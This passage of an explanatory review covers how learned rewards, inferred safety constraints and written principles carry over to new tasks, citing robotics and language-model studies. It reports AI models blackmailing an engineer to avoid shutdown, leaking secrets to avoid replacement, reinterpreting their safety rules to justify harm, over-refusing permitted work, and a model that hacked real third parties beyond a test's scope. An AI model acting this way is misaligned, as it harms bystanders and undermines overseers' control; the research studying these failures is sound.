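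The remaining 5.22 points are harder to interpret because the datasets differ in several ways. The preferred answers in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful. HelpSteer3 uses graded judgements from several people, Anthropic Helpful uses simple choices, and UltraFeedback uses ratings by GPT-4. Some of the loss may therefore reflect raters who want different things, and a model can't learn what the other raters want from HelpSteer3, however carefully it is trained. This may be why anchoring failed for one of the Qwen models. After training on HelpSteer3, the anchored student scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 59.4% for the ordinary student.

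Reward models transferred well between some pairs of datasets and much less well between others. A Qwen model trained on the original labels of Anthropic Helpful scored 75.2% on UltraFeedback, only 2.2 points below a model trained on UltraFeedback itself. The same comparison showed a loss of 12.9 points for transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful.

### Known and unknown shortcuts

A reward model for language can learn to use length as a shortcut for quality. If raters tend to prefer thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long, the model can predict many of the raters' choices by rewarding length. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, try to remove several such shortcuts at once, including length, tone and flattery of the user.

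The PRISM method first measures the suspected shortcuts in every answer. Length is a count, and GPT-4o rates flattery from 0 to 10. PRISM then adds a training penalty for any correlation between the reward and these features. It also requires the network to produce a slightly larger score difference for pairs of answers that are alike in these features, since length can't explain why a rater preferred one of two equally long answers.

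On RewardBench, a test for reward models, PRISM scored 87.8% with Llama-3 8B. The paper reports 83.6% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size, but that model's four category scores average 84.7%, so the gain is probably about three points. On RM-Bench, a second test, the ordinary model's scores correlated strongly with length and noticeably with tone and flattery, while PRISM's correlations were near zero. PRISM also had the highest average on RM-Bench, 71.0%, but it scored 46.9% on the hardest pairs, which is worse than guessing. Even without those shortcuts, the model evidently doesn't recognise quality reliably.

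The method needs somebody to draw up the list, so for the robot in the building, an engineer would have to suspect that colour could be a problem before seeing a green exit. The list can also include features that the reward presumably should reflect, such as helpfulness, which GPT-4o rates for PRISM.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for failures without starting from a list of known ones. They use the reward model to steer a language model towards answers that should clearly count as good or bad but that the reward model scores the wrong way round. They add these answers to the training data with the right labels and retrain the reward model. The main experiments used two datasets about helpful and harmless answers, and the additions enlarged the training sets by about 10%.

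The retrained models were more robust on average when the test answers contained padding, repetition or misspellings, but slightly less robust when they contained words in capitals. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops could be due to chance. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim robustness to every kind of rewording. Their search can find only failures that the language model can write, and it depends on the labels still being correct for the steered answers.

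### New objects for a robot arm

A person shows a robot arm how to pack a bag for an art class by putting in a paintbrush. The next class needs modelling clay, which looks nothing like a paintbrush. A toothbrush resembles a paintbrush in both name and shape. A reward fitted to the paintbrush may give the clay or the toothbrush an arbitrary score.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the learned reward unchanged and translates the new scene into terms it can handle. A language model first compares the person's demonstrations with other movements in the same scenes to infer what the person is trying to do, such as "pack art supplies". It then classifies each new object as relevant or irrelevant to that purpose. The system treats a relevant object as the corresponding training object, so that clay counts as a paintbrush, and an irrelevant one as a "distractor". The old reward function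 then scores the translated movement, with the arm's real positions unchanged.

The tests covered four tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. For each scene, the researchers checked 250 pairs of movements to see whether the reward was higher for the movement the person would prefer. GIFT's success rate was about 20% higher than that of the next best method on packing a bag and storing things in a drawer, and about 7% higher on carrying a mug and sweeping around a spill. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by asking the language model without first inferring a purpose. In trials with a real arm and unfamiliar objects, GIFT also favoured packing the clay and storing a phone among the valuables.

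The reward function in this system works much like a specification pattern. Its scoring is fixed, and a language model fills in the objects, as RoboGuard's language model does for formulas. It also has similar weak points. For example, if the model infers "pack painting supplies" instead of "pack art supplies", the clay stays on the table. Amin and colleagues also gave the system descriptions of the objects, which a robot would normally have to get from its cameras. The system cannot abstain when its inference is uncertain.

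Learned rewards can also train new agents on new objects without any translation. Mu, Liu and Su (2024) did this in *DrS* for three families of tasks: moving objects to a target, opening cabinet doors and turning taps. The tasks had more than 1,000 variants in total, each with a different object. They learned a reward on some variants and used it to train agents from scratch on others. These agents learned faster and performed better than agents trained on a simple success signal, and on some tasks they matched agents trained on expert-written rewards.

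DrS trains its reward networks to tell successful attempts from failed ones, a difference that remains however good the agent gets. Many earlier methods instead train the network to tell the agent's attempts from a person's demonstrations. As the agent improves, the two become indistinguishable, and the network ends up giving everything a score of ½, which is useless to a new agent.

It also divides each task into stages. Opening a door, for example, consists of approaching the handle, grasping it and pulling, and then letting go while the door stays still. Each stage has its own network, D, and the reward in stage k is k + ⅓ tanh(D). Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, rewards lie between 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1 and between 1.67 and 2.33 in stage 2. The agent therefore gets a higher reward per step in the next stage, whatever errors the networks make within a stage.

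People have to write the tests that identify the stages. The cabinet door task needs two, "the robot has grasped the handle" and "the door is open far enough", whereas the expert's reward took more than 100 lines of code. These tests are atomic propositions, and engineers must ground them again wherever they train a new agent. Part of what carried over to the new doors was therefore written by hand. Mu and colleagues also limit their claim to tasks with the same success criterion, so a reward for opening doors would not help a robot learn to turn taps.

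### New goals and new hazards

None of these repairs handles a complete change of task. A reward model for the lunch robot combines progress towards the customer and distance from wheelchair users in a single number. When the robot switches to collecting library books, its engineers will want to keep the part about wheelchair users and discard the part about the customer, but an ordinary reward network gives them no way to separate the two. They could collect new comparisons for the new job, or learn the safety constraint separately from the start.

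New hazards are a problem for GIFT in particular. Suppose somebody puts a lit candle on the table while the arm is packing art supplies. The candle becomes a distractor because it isn't an art supply. If no demonstration involved fire, the reward hasn't been trained to keep a sketchbook away from the flame.

Filming real accidents for raters to judge is hardly practical, so Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, collect clips in a learned simulator. They train the simulator on recordings of a car-racing game, without any scores. A person then drives in it for a few minutes and may go off the track on purpose, which supplies the kind of bad behaviour that was missing from the HalfCheetah clips. In the original game, the agent uses the resulting reward model to choose among possible sequences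 of actions.

Raters also say whether they chose a clip for safety reasons. An ordinary preference might count as a 75% probability that the chosen clip is better, and a safety-based preference as 100%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 75% corresponds to a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, while a target of 100% makes the difference grow as large as training allows. In experiments with real users, including these reasons could make the car considerably safer, while sometimes worsening its performance or another aspect of safety.

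The reason affects only the strength of the preference, so the network still has to infer from the clips whether the grass, the pothole or something else was the problem. Because the simulator learns from recordings, it is also unlikely to show raters a pothole if the recorded tracks had none.

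## Safety constraints learned from demonstrations

Written safety rules differ from reward models in two ways. They forbid things outright, whatever the reward, and people write them. If written rules transfer better, either difference could be the reason. *Inverse constraint learning* helps to separate the two because its constraints also forbid things outright, but a program infers them from demonstrations of safe behaviour. It could also help the engineers who want to give the lunch robot a new job, since it learns the constraint separately from the job.

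### What the demonstrator avoided

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) write in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that most rewards amount to "do this task while not doing these other things". Engineers can often specify the task easily, so only the prohibitions have to be learned.

Suppose a person steers a robot by remote control from a kitchen to a library, and the reward is −1 for every second the trip takes. The quickest route crosses a courtyard and takes 60 seconds, but she steers the robot around the courtyard, which takes 90. Her detour lowers the reward by 30, so something about the courtyard is presumably off limits, even if a program learning from her route can't identify what.

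Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turn this inference into a game between two players, both of them programs. The policy player looks for the behaviour with the highest reward that the current constraint allows. The constraint player then looks for a constraint that penalises this behaviour as much as possible compared with the demonstrator's. If J(π, c) is the expected total cost of policy π under constraint c, and π_E is the demonstrator's policy, the constraint player tries to maximise

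J(π, c) − J(π_E, c),

averaged over all the policies found so far.

With no constraint in the first round, the policy crosses the courtyard. The constraint player then penalizes crossing the courtyard, which the demonstrator never does. In the second round the policy takes a 75-second route through a loading bay, and the constraint player penalizes that too. Eventually no permitted route is quicker than the demonstrator's. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, at least one of the constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and is almost as safe.

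However, the proof covers only the demonstrated task. A constraint that forbids everything except the route from the kitchen to the library would also explain the demonstration. Many learning algorithms make this outcome more likely because they add randomness to the policy. The policy then occasionally visits almost every place it can reach, so the constraint player can increase its score by forbidding every place the demonstrator didn't visit. A robot with this constraint could still reach the library, but it might have no permitted route to the gym.

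### Demonstrations of several tasks

If somebody also demonstrates the trip to the gym, forbidding the path to the gym would penalise that demonstrator. Each further task shows that more places are allowed, but still nobody takes the shortcut through the courtyard. The argument holds only if the forbidden places and the dynamics are the same in every task, as Kim and colleagues assume.

Their sufficient condition for identifying the constraint exactly requires as many different demonstrator policies as there are state-action pairs, which is already ten for the corridor with five cells and two actions. They also prove a more practical result. With enough training tasks from the same distribution as the new tasks, the learned constraint leads to policies that are on average nearly as safe and successful as the demonstrators, though individual tasks could still go wrong.

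One experiment tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for doing so, and the learner had to infer where the walls were. The ten tasks had different starting points and goals. A constraint learned from a single task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them didn't work either. With one constraint trained on all ten tasks, the learner recovered the maze approximately, and its policies matched the demonstrators' reward and safety.

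The learner had demonstrations of all ten tasks, so the experiment didn't measure performance on a new task. But an approximately correct map of the walls should be useful for other routes through the maze.

### A formula with one learned blank

Engineers sometimes know the form of a rule except for one number. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, consider rules such as "never go behind the line at position θ", an absence pattern in which only θ is unknown. They first learn a model of the robot's dynamics from a single demonstration, then look for the value of θ that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal.

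The method estimated −2.98 for a simulated two-legged runner, where the true value was −3, and found the exact value for a quadcopter. For a version of the ant, it estimated −2.05 instead of −3, which would forbid a strip of safe ground. That demonstration seems to have been further from optimal. So a person can choose the form of the constraint and let a program estimate the missing value, provided that the demonstrator performs the task well.

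When the form of the constraint is unknown, Zhang and colleagues represent it with a neural network. In the usual game, the policy player discovers forbidden shortcuts by taking them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not among pedestrians. Their method instead makes small changes to the demonstrator's actions and predicts the results with the learned dynamics. If a changed version would have received more reward than the original, an optimal demonstrator must have had a reason to avoid it, so the method treats it as a violation.

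In four simulated mazes, the researchers scored each learned forbidden area by dividing its overlap with the true one by the total area the two cover. The new method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the earlier method ICSDICE, which had also received recordings of potentially unsafe behaviour. In five tasks with simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by between 35% and 97% relative to ICSDICE but did not eliminate them. One version of the ant robot spent an average of 15 out of 1,000 steps in violation.

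The method needs a known reward, and the accuracy of the violations it generates depends on the learned dynamics, which may be wrong away from the demonstrations. None of the experiments transferred a learned constraint to a robot with different dynamics.

### New robots and new objects

Anwar and colleagues did test whether a learned constraint transfers. They trained one on the ant, which earned reward for moving away from its starting point but was not allowed to go more than three units backwards. They then used the constraint to train two other simulated robots. One was the same ant with two legs disabled, and the other was a simple "point" robot with a different task, moving in a circle that lay partly in the forbidden area.

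Both new robots performed about as well as an expert that knew the true constraint. Two comparison methods also produced robots that never entered the forbidden area, but their constraints forbade too much. Those robots earned less than one trained without any constraint, whose runs ended as soon as it entered the forbidden area. One of the comparison methods had performed as well as Anwar and colleagues' method on the original ant, so a test on that robot alone would not have revealed the problem. Their method penalizes constraints that forbid too much, which may have helped.

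People also contributed to the transfer by deciding that the rule should be about position, although the program learned where the line was. Most of the 113 numbers that describe the ant's state, such as its joint angles, have no counterpart in the point robot, so for that test the researchers retrained the constraint on the ant's position alone.

People can also help by specifying what belongs to the task. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) require only a list of features that the task reward may depend on, not the complete reward. When a robot carries an object on a tray, these features are the positions of the tray and the goal. The program uses them to find the task reward that explains as much of the demonstrated behaviour as possible, and treats the rest, such as keeping the object upright, as the constraint.

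In one study, researchers learned a constraint from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, which must not tilt by more than 15 degrees. They then used the constraint to train new policies for objects that have other shapes and balance differently. In simulation, up to 89.1% of attempts with new objects succeeded. The success rates of three earlier methods, including Anwar and colleagues', dropped sharply when the object changed. In a separate test, the constraints from the earlier methods correlated strongly with the task reward, which suggests that they still contained parts of the old task. A real robot arm also learned to carry a T-shaped object using a constraint learned from the bar.

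### A car and a tree

A car is driving at 12 m/s towards a tree that has fallen across a narrow forest track. The *failure set* contains the states in which the car has hit the tree. The backward reachable tube also contains the states in which a crash is unavoidable. If the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s², it needs 12²/(2 × 8) = 9 metres to stop. At 4 m/s², it needs 18 metres.

| Distance from the tree at 12 m/s | In the failure set? | In the tube with strong brakes? | In the tube with weak brakes? |
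|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 m | no | yes | yes |
| 12 m | no | no | yes |
| 20 m | no | no | no |

A safe driver never gets within 5 metres of a tree at a speed where even strong brakes couldn't prevent a crash. Someone who sees only safe demonstrations can't tell whether the driver is following a rule against being that close at that speed or only avoiding the crash. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that this ambiguity is general. The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failure states themselves. A driver who avoids failure must therefore stay out of the tube, and staying out of the tube is enough to avoid failure. The best policies under the two constraints are the same, so the demonstrations are too.

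They also prove that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers exactly the tube. The learner starts without a constraint and explores every state. The best way to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's is then to score each state s by

c(s) = log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s)),

where ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) measure how often the learner and the demonstrator visit that state. Inside the tube ρ_E is zero, so the score is infinite and the state counts as forbidden. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally. In practice this requires demonstrations of many tasks, and any safe state that none of them covers may look forbidden too.

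An experiment tested this with two simulated cars and a round obstacle. Both cars roll forward at a speed of 0.6, and a disturbance such as wind can push them at up to 0.6 in each direction. The agile car can change its speed by up to 1.5, and the sluggish one by only 0.7. When the strongest wind pushes them towards the obstacle, the agile car can still back away at 0.3, but the sluggish car keeps moving forward at 0.5 or more. The sluggish car's tube is therefore much larger than the obstacle, while the agile car's tube is about the same size as the obstacle.

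Qadri and colleagues ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on demonstrations of about 200 tasks. The learned constraints resembled the tubes that Qadri and colleagues had computed from the cars' equations, with errors they attribute to gaps in the demonstrations. They note that earlier research mostly used agile systems, so the algorithms appeared to have learned the failure set.

The effect of a constraint after a dynamics change depends on how the new car uses it. Suppose a weak-braked car receives the strong-braked car's constraint and only checks whether its current state is allowed. At 12 metres from the tree, it passes the check but can no longer stop in time. If it instead plans ahead using its own dynamics, it will brake early enough, because it has to stay out of the forbidden states for the whole run.

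Transfer in the other direction makes the car too cautious. At 12 m/s, a strong-braked car with the weak-braked car's constraint has to stay 18 metres from the tree, though 9 would be enough. Elsewhere it might find no permitted route. Qadri and colleagues expect some needless caution even when a moderately agile car's constraint is given to a less agile car, but this seems inconsistent with their own argument. To avoid crashing, the less agile car must stay out of its own tube, which contains the smaller tube it received, so the constraint rules out nothing it could safely do. Qadri and colleagues worked through these cases on paper and ran no transfer experiment.

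A computed shield goes out of date in the same way, since it also depends on the tube. But its engineers can measure the new brakes and compute a new tube from the written failure set, "never hit the tree". The learned constraint doesn't include a separate failure set, so it can't be updated this way.

One proposal for recovering the failure set is to learn constraints from machines with different dynamics and forbid only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. Qadri and colleagues have not tested this. For the two cars in the table, the result would be the strong-braked car's tube, so the method needs at least one very agile demonstrator.

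They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. If the forest program is given only the car's distance from the tree and not its speed, then a single demonstration of a car creeping up to the tree shows that short distances are allowed, and only contact remains forbidden. This may partly explain why the ant's constraint worked for the point robot, since the researchers had restricted it to position. But such a constraint has to be combined with planning, because a fast car would not violate it until impact.

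### Copying safe behaviour on new tasks

The methods described so far extract a constraint, then compute new behaviour that respects it. Developers often skip the constraint and train a network to copy a safe teacher. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues that safe behaviour is inherently harder to transfer to new tasks than behaviour that ignores safety. A drone that ignores obstacles can fly straight to its target, so moving the target by a metre hardly changes the route. If the drone has to avoid an obstacle, the same move may send it around the other side.

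Their theory concerns a simpler kind of system, in which the next state is

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t.

Here x is the state, u is the control and w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The matrix Q defines the task by setting the penalty on each deviation from the desired state, and the matrix R sets the penalty on using the controls. Each Q has a best controller K(Q), which calculates the control from the state. The ordinary controller minimises the average penalty under random disturbances, while the safe one minimises the penalty under the worst disturbances of limited total size.

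Slutzky and colleagues compare how sharply the two controllers can change when the task changes. Their measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in K and the change in Q that caused it. The higher it is, the harder it tends to be to predict the controller for a new task from those for known tasks. They prove that, under certain conditions,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe).

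The norms ‖A‖, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ measure the sizes of the matrices, and α, which is between 0 and 1, measures the extent to which the extreme values of A, B and R occur in the same direction. In one simulation, ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, so the factor is about 0.24/‖A‖. If ‖A‖ is 0.05, the safe controller's constant must be at least 4.9 times the ordinary controller's. If ‖A‖ is 0.3, the factor is 0.8, and the theorem doesn't determine which constant is higher. In the simulations, the safe controller's constant was consistently higher, even for random systems that did not meet the theorem's conditions.

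They then trained networks ("students") to imitate teachers that either followed safety requirements or ignored them. For the linear system and a simulated quadcopter, the table gives the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's actions, relative to the squared size of the teacher's action. For the office software, it gives the percentage of the student's actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's.

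| Setting | Teacher | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | safe | 0.02% | 40.2% |
| Linear system | ignores safety | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Quadcopter | avoids forbidden areas | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter | withstands wind | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Quadcopter | ignores safety | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Office software | safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Office software | ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |

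In the linear setting, networks trained on the exact controllers instead of examples of their actions still had 12.7% error on new tasks for the safe controllers and 0.14% for the others.

Each quadcopter task was to reach a target position. Students trained on 30 targets and were tested on ten others. The space contained 25 forbidden cubes, which stayed in the same places for every target. In the wind version, an adversary could push the quadcopter with a force of up to a fifth of its weight.

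The office software managed customer records. The 30 task types included creating an account and updating a contact, and the researchers used 24 for training and six for testing. The teacher was GPT-5.2, and the safe version had seven safety rules in its prompt. For example, it had to notify the user before saving personal data, and give a warning immediately before entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits. Each task type had nine demonstrations with different names and numbers, some of them deliberately invalid. The student, a Llama model with about one billion parameters, never saw the rules and had to learn from the teacher's actions when a warning was necessary.

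On new types of task, the student of the safe teacher made 9.5 percentage points more errors than on familiar ones, compared with 1.2 points for the other student. But any departure from the teacher's exact action counts as an error, even a warning in different words, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the extra errors broke a safety rule. The quadcopter results likewise measure differences from the teacher's controls, not flights into forbidden cubes. The experiments therefore show that safe behaviour was harder to copy on new tasks, but not how much more dangerous the students were.

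Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough. They suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between them, but they don't test any remedy.

A separate constraint might be one such representation. The forbidden cubes stay the same when the target and the safe routes change, so a planner given the cubes doesn't have to learn how the routes depend on the target. For the office software, the researchers had already written programs that check a record of actions against the seven rules. A monitor based on these programs could in principle block an invalid phone number until the agent had warned the user, on all 30 types of task and without new demonstrations.

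## Constitutions and other written principles used in training

The student model that learned to run office software had to infer its teacher's seven safety rules from examples. Since language models can read, developers can also use the written rules directly. They can have a model judge answers against the text, train on answers that include reasons, train on documents about the text, or put the text in the prompt for every task. In each case, people write the principles, but the model has to learn what they require in a particular situation.

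### Critique, revision and AI preferences

Anthropic researchers introduced a method called *Constitutional AI* in 2022. AI companies had mostly relied on people to compare answers for harmlessness. In Constitutional AI, a model makes these comparisons instead, using a short list of principles written in ordinary English.

In the first stage, the model answers a request likely to draw a harmful reply. A program then picks a principle at random and prompts the model to criticise its answer against that principle, then rewrite it. After one or more rounds, the developers train the original model on the final answers.

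In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each request, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human raters' choices in training a reward model, which then scores answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

People write the principles and the standard requests for criticism and rewriting. Learned networks produce the criticisms and choices, and the reward model and final policy are themselves learned. The finished model runs without the text, so no component checks its answers against the principles. The reward model can also learn shortcuts such as length, just as one fitted to human choices can.

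### Examples with and without reasons

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models from across the industry sometimes did serious harm when acting as agents in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the Claude 4 models and tried several remedies. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so although blackmail was still wrong in the dilemmas, the goals and tools were new to the models. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the training left a gap, and that as agents the models fell back on what they had absorbed from their original training text, which includes science fiction about badly behaved machines.

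The main experiments put Claude Sonnet 4 through three tests in which it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of runs on average. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of examples.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
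| The same kind of dilemmas, good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The model behaves well in every example in the first dataset, but training on 10,000 of them made little difference. For the second dataset, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training on the answers. The model behaves no better in these examples than in the first set, but it more often explains its behaviour in terms of ethics and values.

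The researchers also tried selecting examples with the reward model Anthropic was using at the time, but this worked even worse than the first dataset. They believe the reward model, like Claude itself, evaluated these situations poorly. This is another case of a reward model failing outside its training conditions.

Training on dilemmas close to the tests had a more serious drawback. It lowered the misbehaviour rate in the tests but not in an automated assessment that covers a wider range of bad behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

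In the advice dataset, the user, rather than the model, faces the dilemma. For example, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to disrupt more of the network before needing human approval. One copy of Claude drafts an answer, and another rewrites it to better fit the relevant section of the constitution. Without this rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The advice dataset also led to the best overall result on the automated assessment.

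Advice in a conversation is very different from an agent's actions, so this is good evidence of transfer to a new kind of task. It is weaker evidence about new hazards, because the researchers had told the model that generated the scenarios that they were worried about a model's readiness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The experiment also does not fully isolate the effect of adding reasons, because the rewriting step may have improved the answers in other ways.

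In a simpler change, the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary conversations with harmful requests and made the system prompts (the developer's instructions) more varied. Behaviour in the tests then improved faster during training, although the model never had to use a tool.

### Documents and stories about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text about the constitution. They had Claude list types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divide each type into subtypes, and write several documents for each subtype with the constitution in the prompt. A fresh copy of Claude then revised every document. The researchers added stories about AI systems that behave admirably. They trained a model on all this text the same way it had been trained on internet text, and then on ordinary conversations. People wrote only the constitution and the instructions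 for generating the documents.

With a large collection of documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because they cover only the blackmail test and the model started with little other safety training. But the stories were not about blackmail or anything else in the tests, and the constitution doesn't directly mention the test scenarios. The documents therefore had less in common with the tests than the advice did, so they are better evidence that written principles can affect behaviour that training gave no examples of. Adding more documents kept lowering the rate, up to the largest collection tried, which had 350 million tokens.

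About 12,000 of the stories showed characters with good "mental health" who, for instance, set boundaries or stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

A model could learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. The experiments give some evidence against this, since models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less. However, the models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", even Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included these methods. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect the documents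 to protect against reinforcement learning that rewards cheating.

### One set of answers, two values

Training examples can fit several principles equally well, just as the clips from the first building fitted both "reach the exit" and "reach the red tile". In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on documents that discuss the developer's model spec and the reasons for it, to influence which principle the model learns. This step comes after general training but before the model sees examples of good behaviour.

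Their simplest experiment uses conversations that express preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these preferences might like affordable things, or American things, or just those cheeses. The researchers trained one copy of a Llama model on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to American values. They then trained both copies on the same conversations.

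The first copy then preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone, without the cheese conversations, had a weaker effect. So the effect of the same examples depended on which documents the model was trained on beforehand. For the robot in the building, the equivalent would be a document explaining that it has to get out, instead of new clips that show a green exit.

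Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model managing a company's email discovers that the company may replace it and could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The model's spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The examples of good behaviour were short conversations without tools.

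| Training | Misbehaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehaviour, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Without the documents, the researchers needed 10 to 60 times as many examples to reach similar results, depending on the model and on whether the examples included reasoning. But with up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 misbehaved almost as rarely without the documents as with them. Documents may therefore matter less to developers who already train on a lot of reasoning, though harder tests might still show a difference.

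The spec in this experiment dealt with self-preservation, which the tests also measured. As with the advice dataset, a principle about a known hazard transferred from conversations to an agent with tools.

The same method can help decide what a spec should contain. Li and colleagues wrote three versions with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added explanations, and one added detailed subrules of about the same length as the explanations. Both additions reduced misbehaviour and "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. With Qwen2.5, policy misuse occurred in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. With Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations reduced policy misuse most, but subrules also helped, so the experiment doesn't support a simple choice of values over rules.

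### Rules supplied at run time

A company that changes its rules every month can't retrain a model each time. It can put the current rules in the prompt, as Sermanet and colleagues do for robots, and have the model reason about them before it answers. People write the rules, and the model interprets them using skills it has already learned.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, tested how well this works for laboratory procedures, children's stories, programming, health education and travel planning. Each of these five settings has about ten safety rules and ten quality rules, such as rules on how to format an answer. Two thirds of the 1,500 requests invite the model to break a safety rule, often in disguised form.

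An answer scores 0 if it breaks any safety rule and 0.3 + 0.7q otherwise, where q is the share of the relevant quality rules that it follows. A safe answer that follows eight of ten relevant quality rules scores 0.86, and a safe refusal that follows none scores 0.3. GPT-4.1 judges which rules each answer follows.

The paper's method, Align3, introduces the rules into the model's reasoning in a fixed order. The model first works on the quality rules. When it is about to finish, the program makes it check its reasoning against the safety rules, and then against all the rules. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, with the rules in its prompt in every row.

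| Method | Answers that broke no safety rule | Quality rules followed | Overall score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 64.3% | 70.6% | 51.0% | 946 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 70.0% | 73.8% | 57.3% | 1,550 |
| Longer reasoning | 70.1% | 73.5% | 57.3% | 1,837 |
| Align3 | 76.4% | 74.8% | 62.9% | 1,832 |

Longer reasoning didn't help by itself. Align3 did better with about the same number of tokens, so the improvement probably came from directing the model's attention to the rules. Even so, almost a quarter of its answers broke at least one safety rule. Having a model repeatedly criticise and rewrite its own answers, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI, helped Qwen3-14B but lowered the score of a smaller Llama model from 44.5% to 35.2%.

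Safety training was not a substitute for the ability to follow a particular organisation's rules. One safety-trained model broke a safety rule in 11% of answers but followed only 37% of the quality rules, because it refused so often. The best model in the comparison, GPT-5-chat, broke a safety rule in 6% of answers and followed 83% of the quality rules. All these models are at least a year old, so current ones may do better.

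### Judging an action and taking it

A model has to understand a principle and apply it at the right moment. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to compromise a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

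Anthropic had used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so it presumably trained Mythos 5 with them too. In its notes during the task, Mythos 5 mistakenly described the people it targeted as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this mistake explained its actions.

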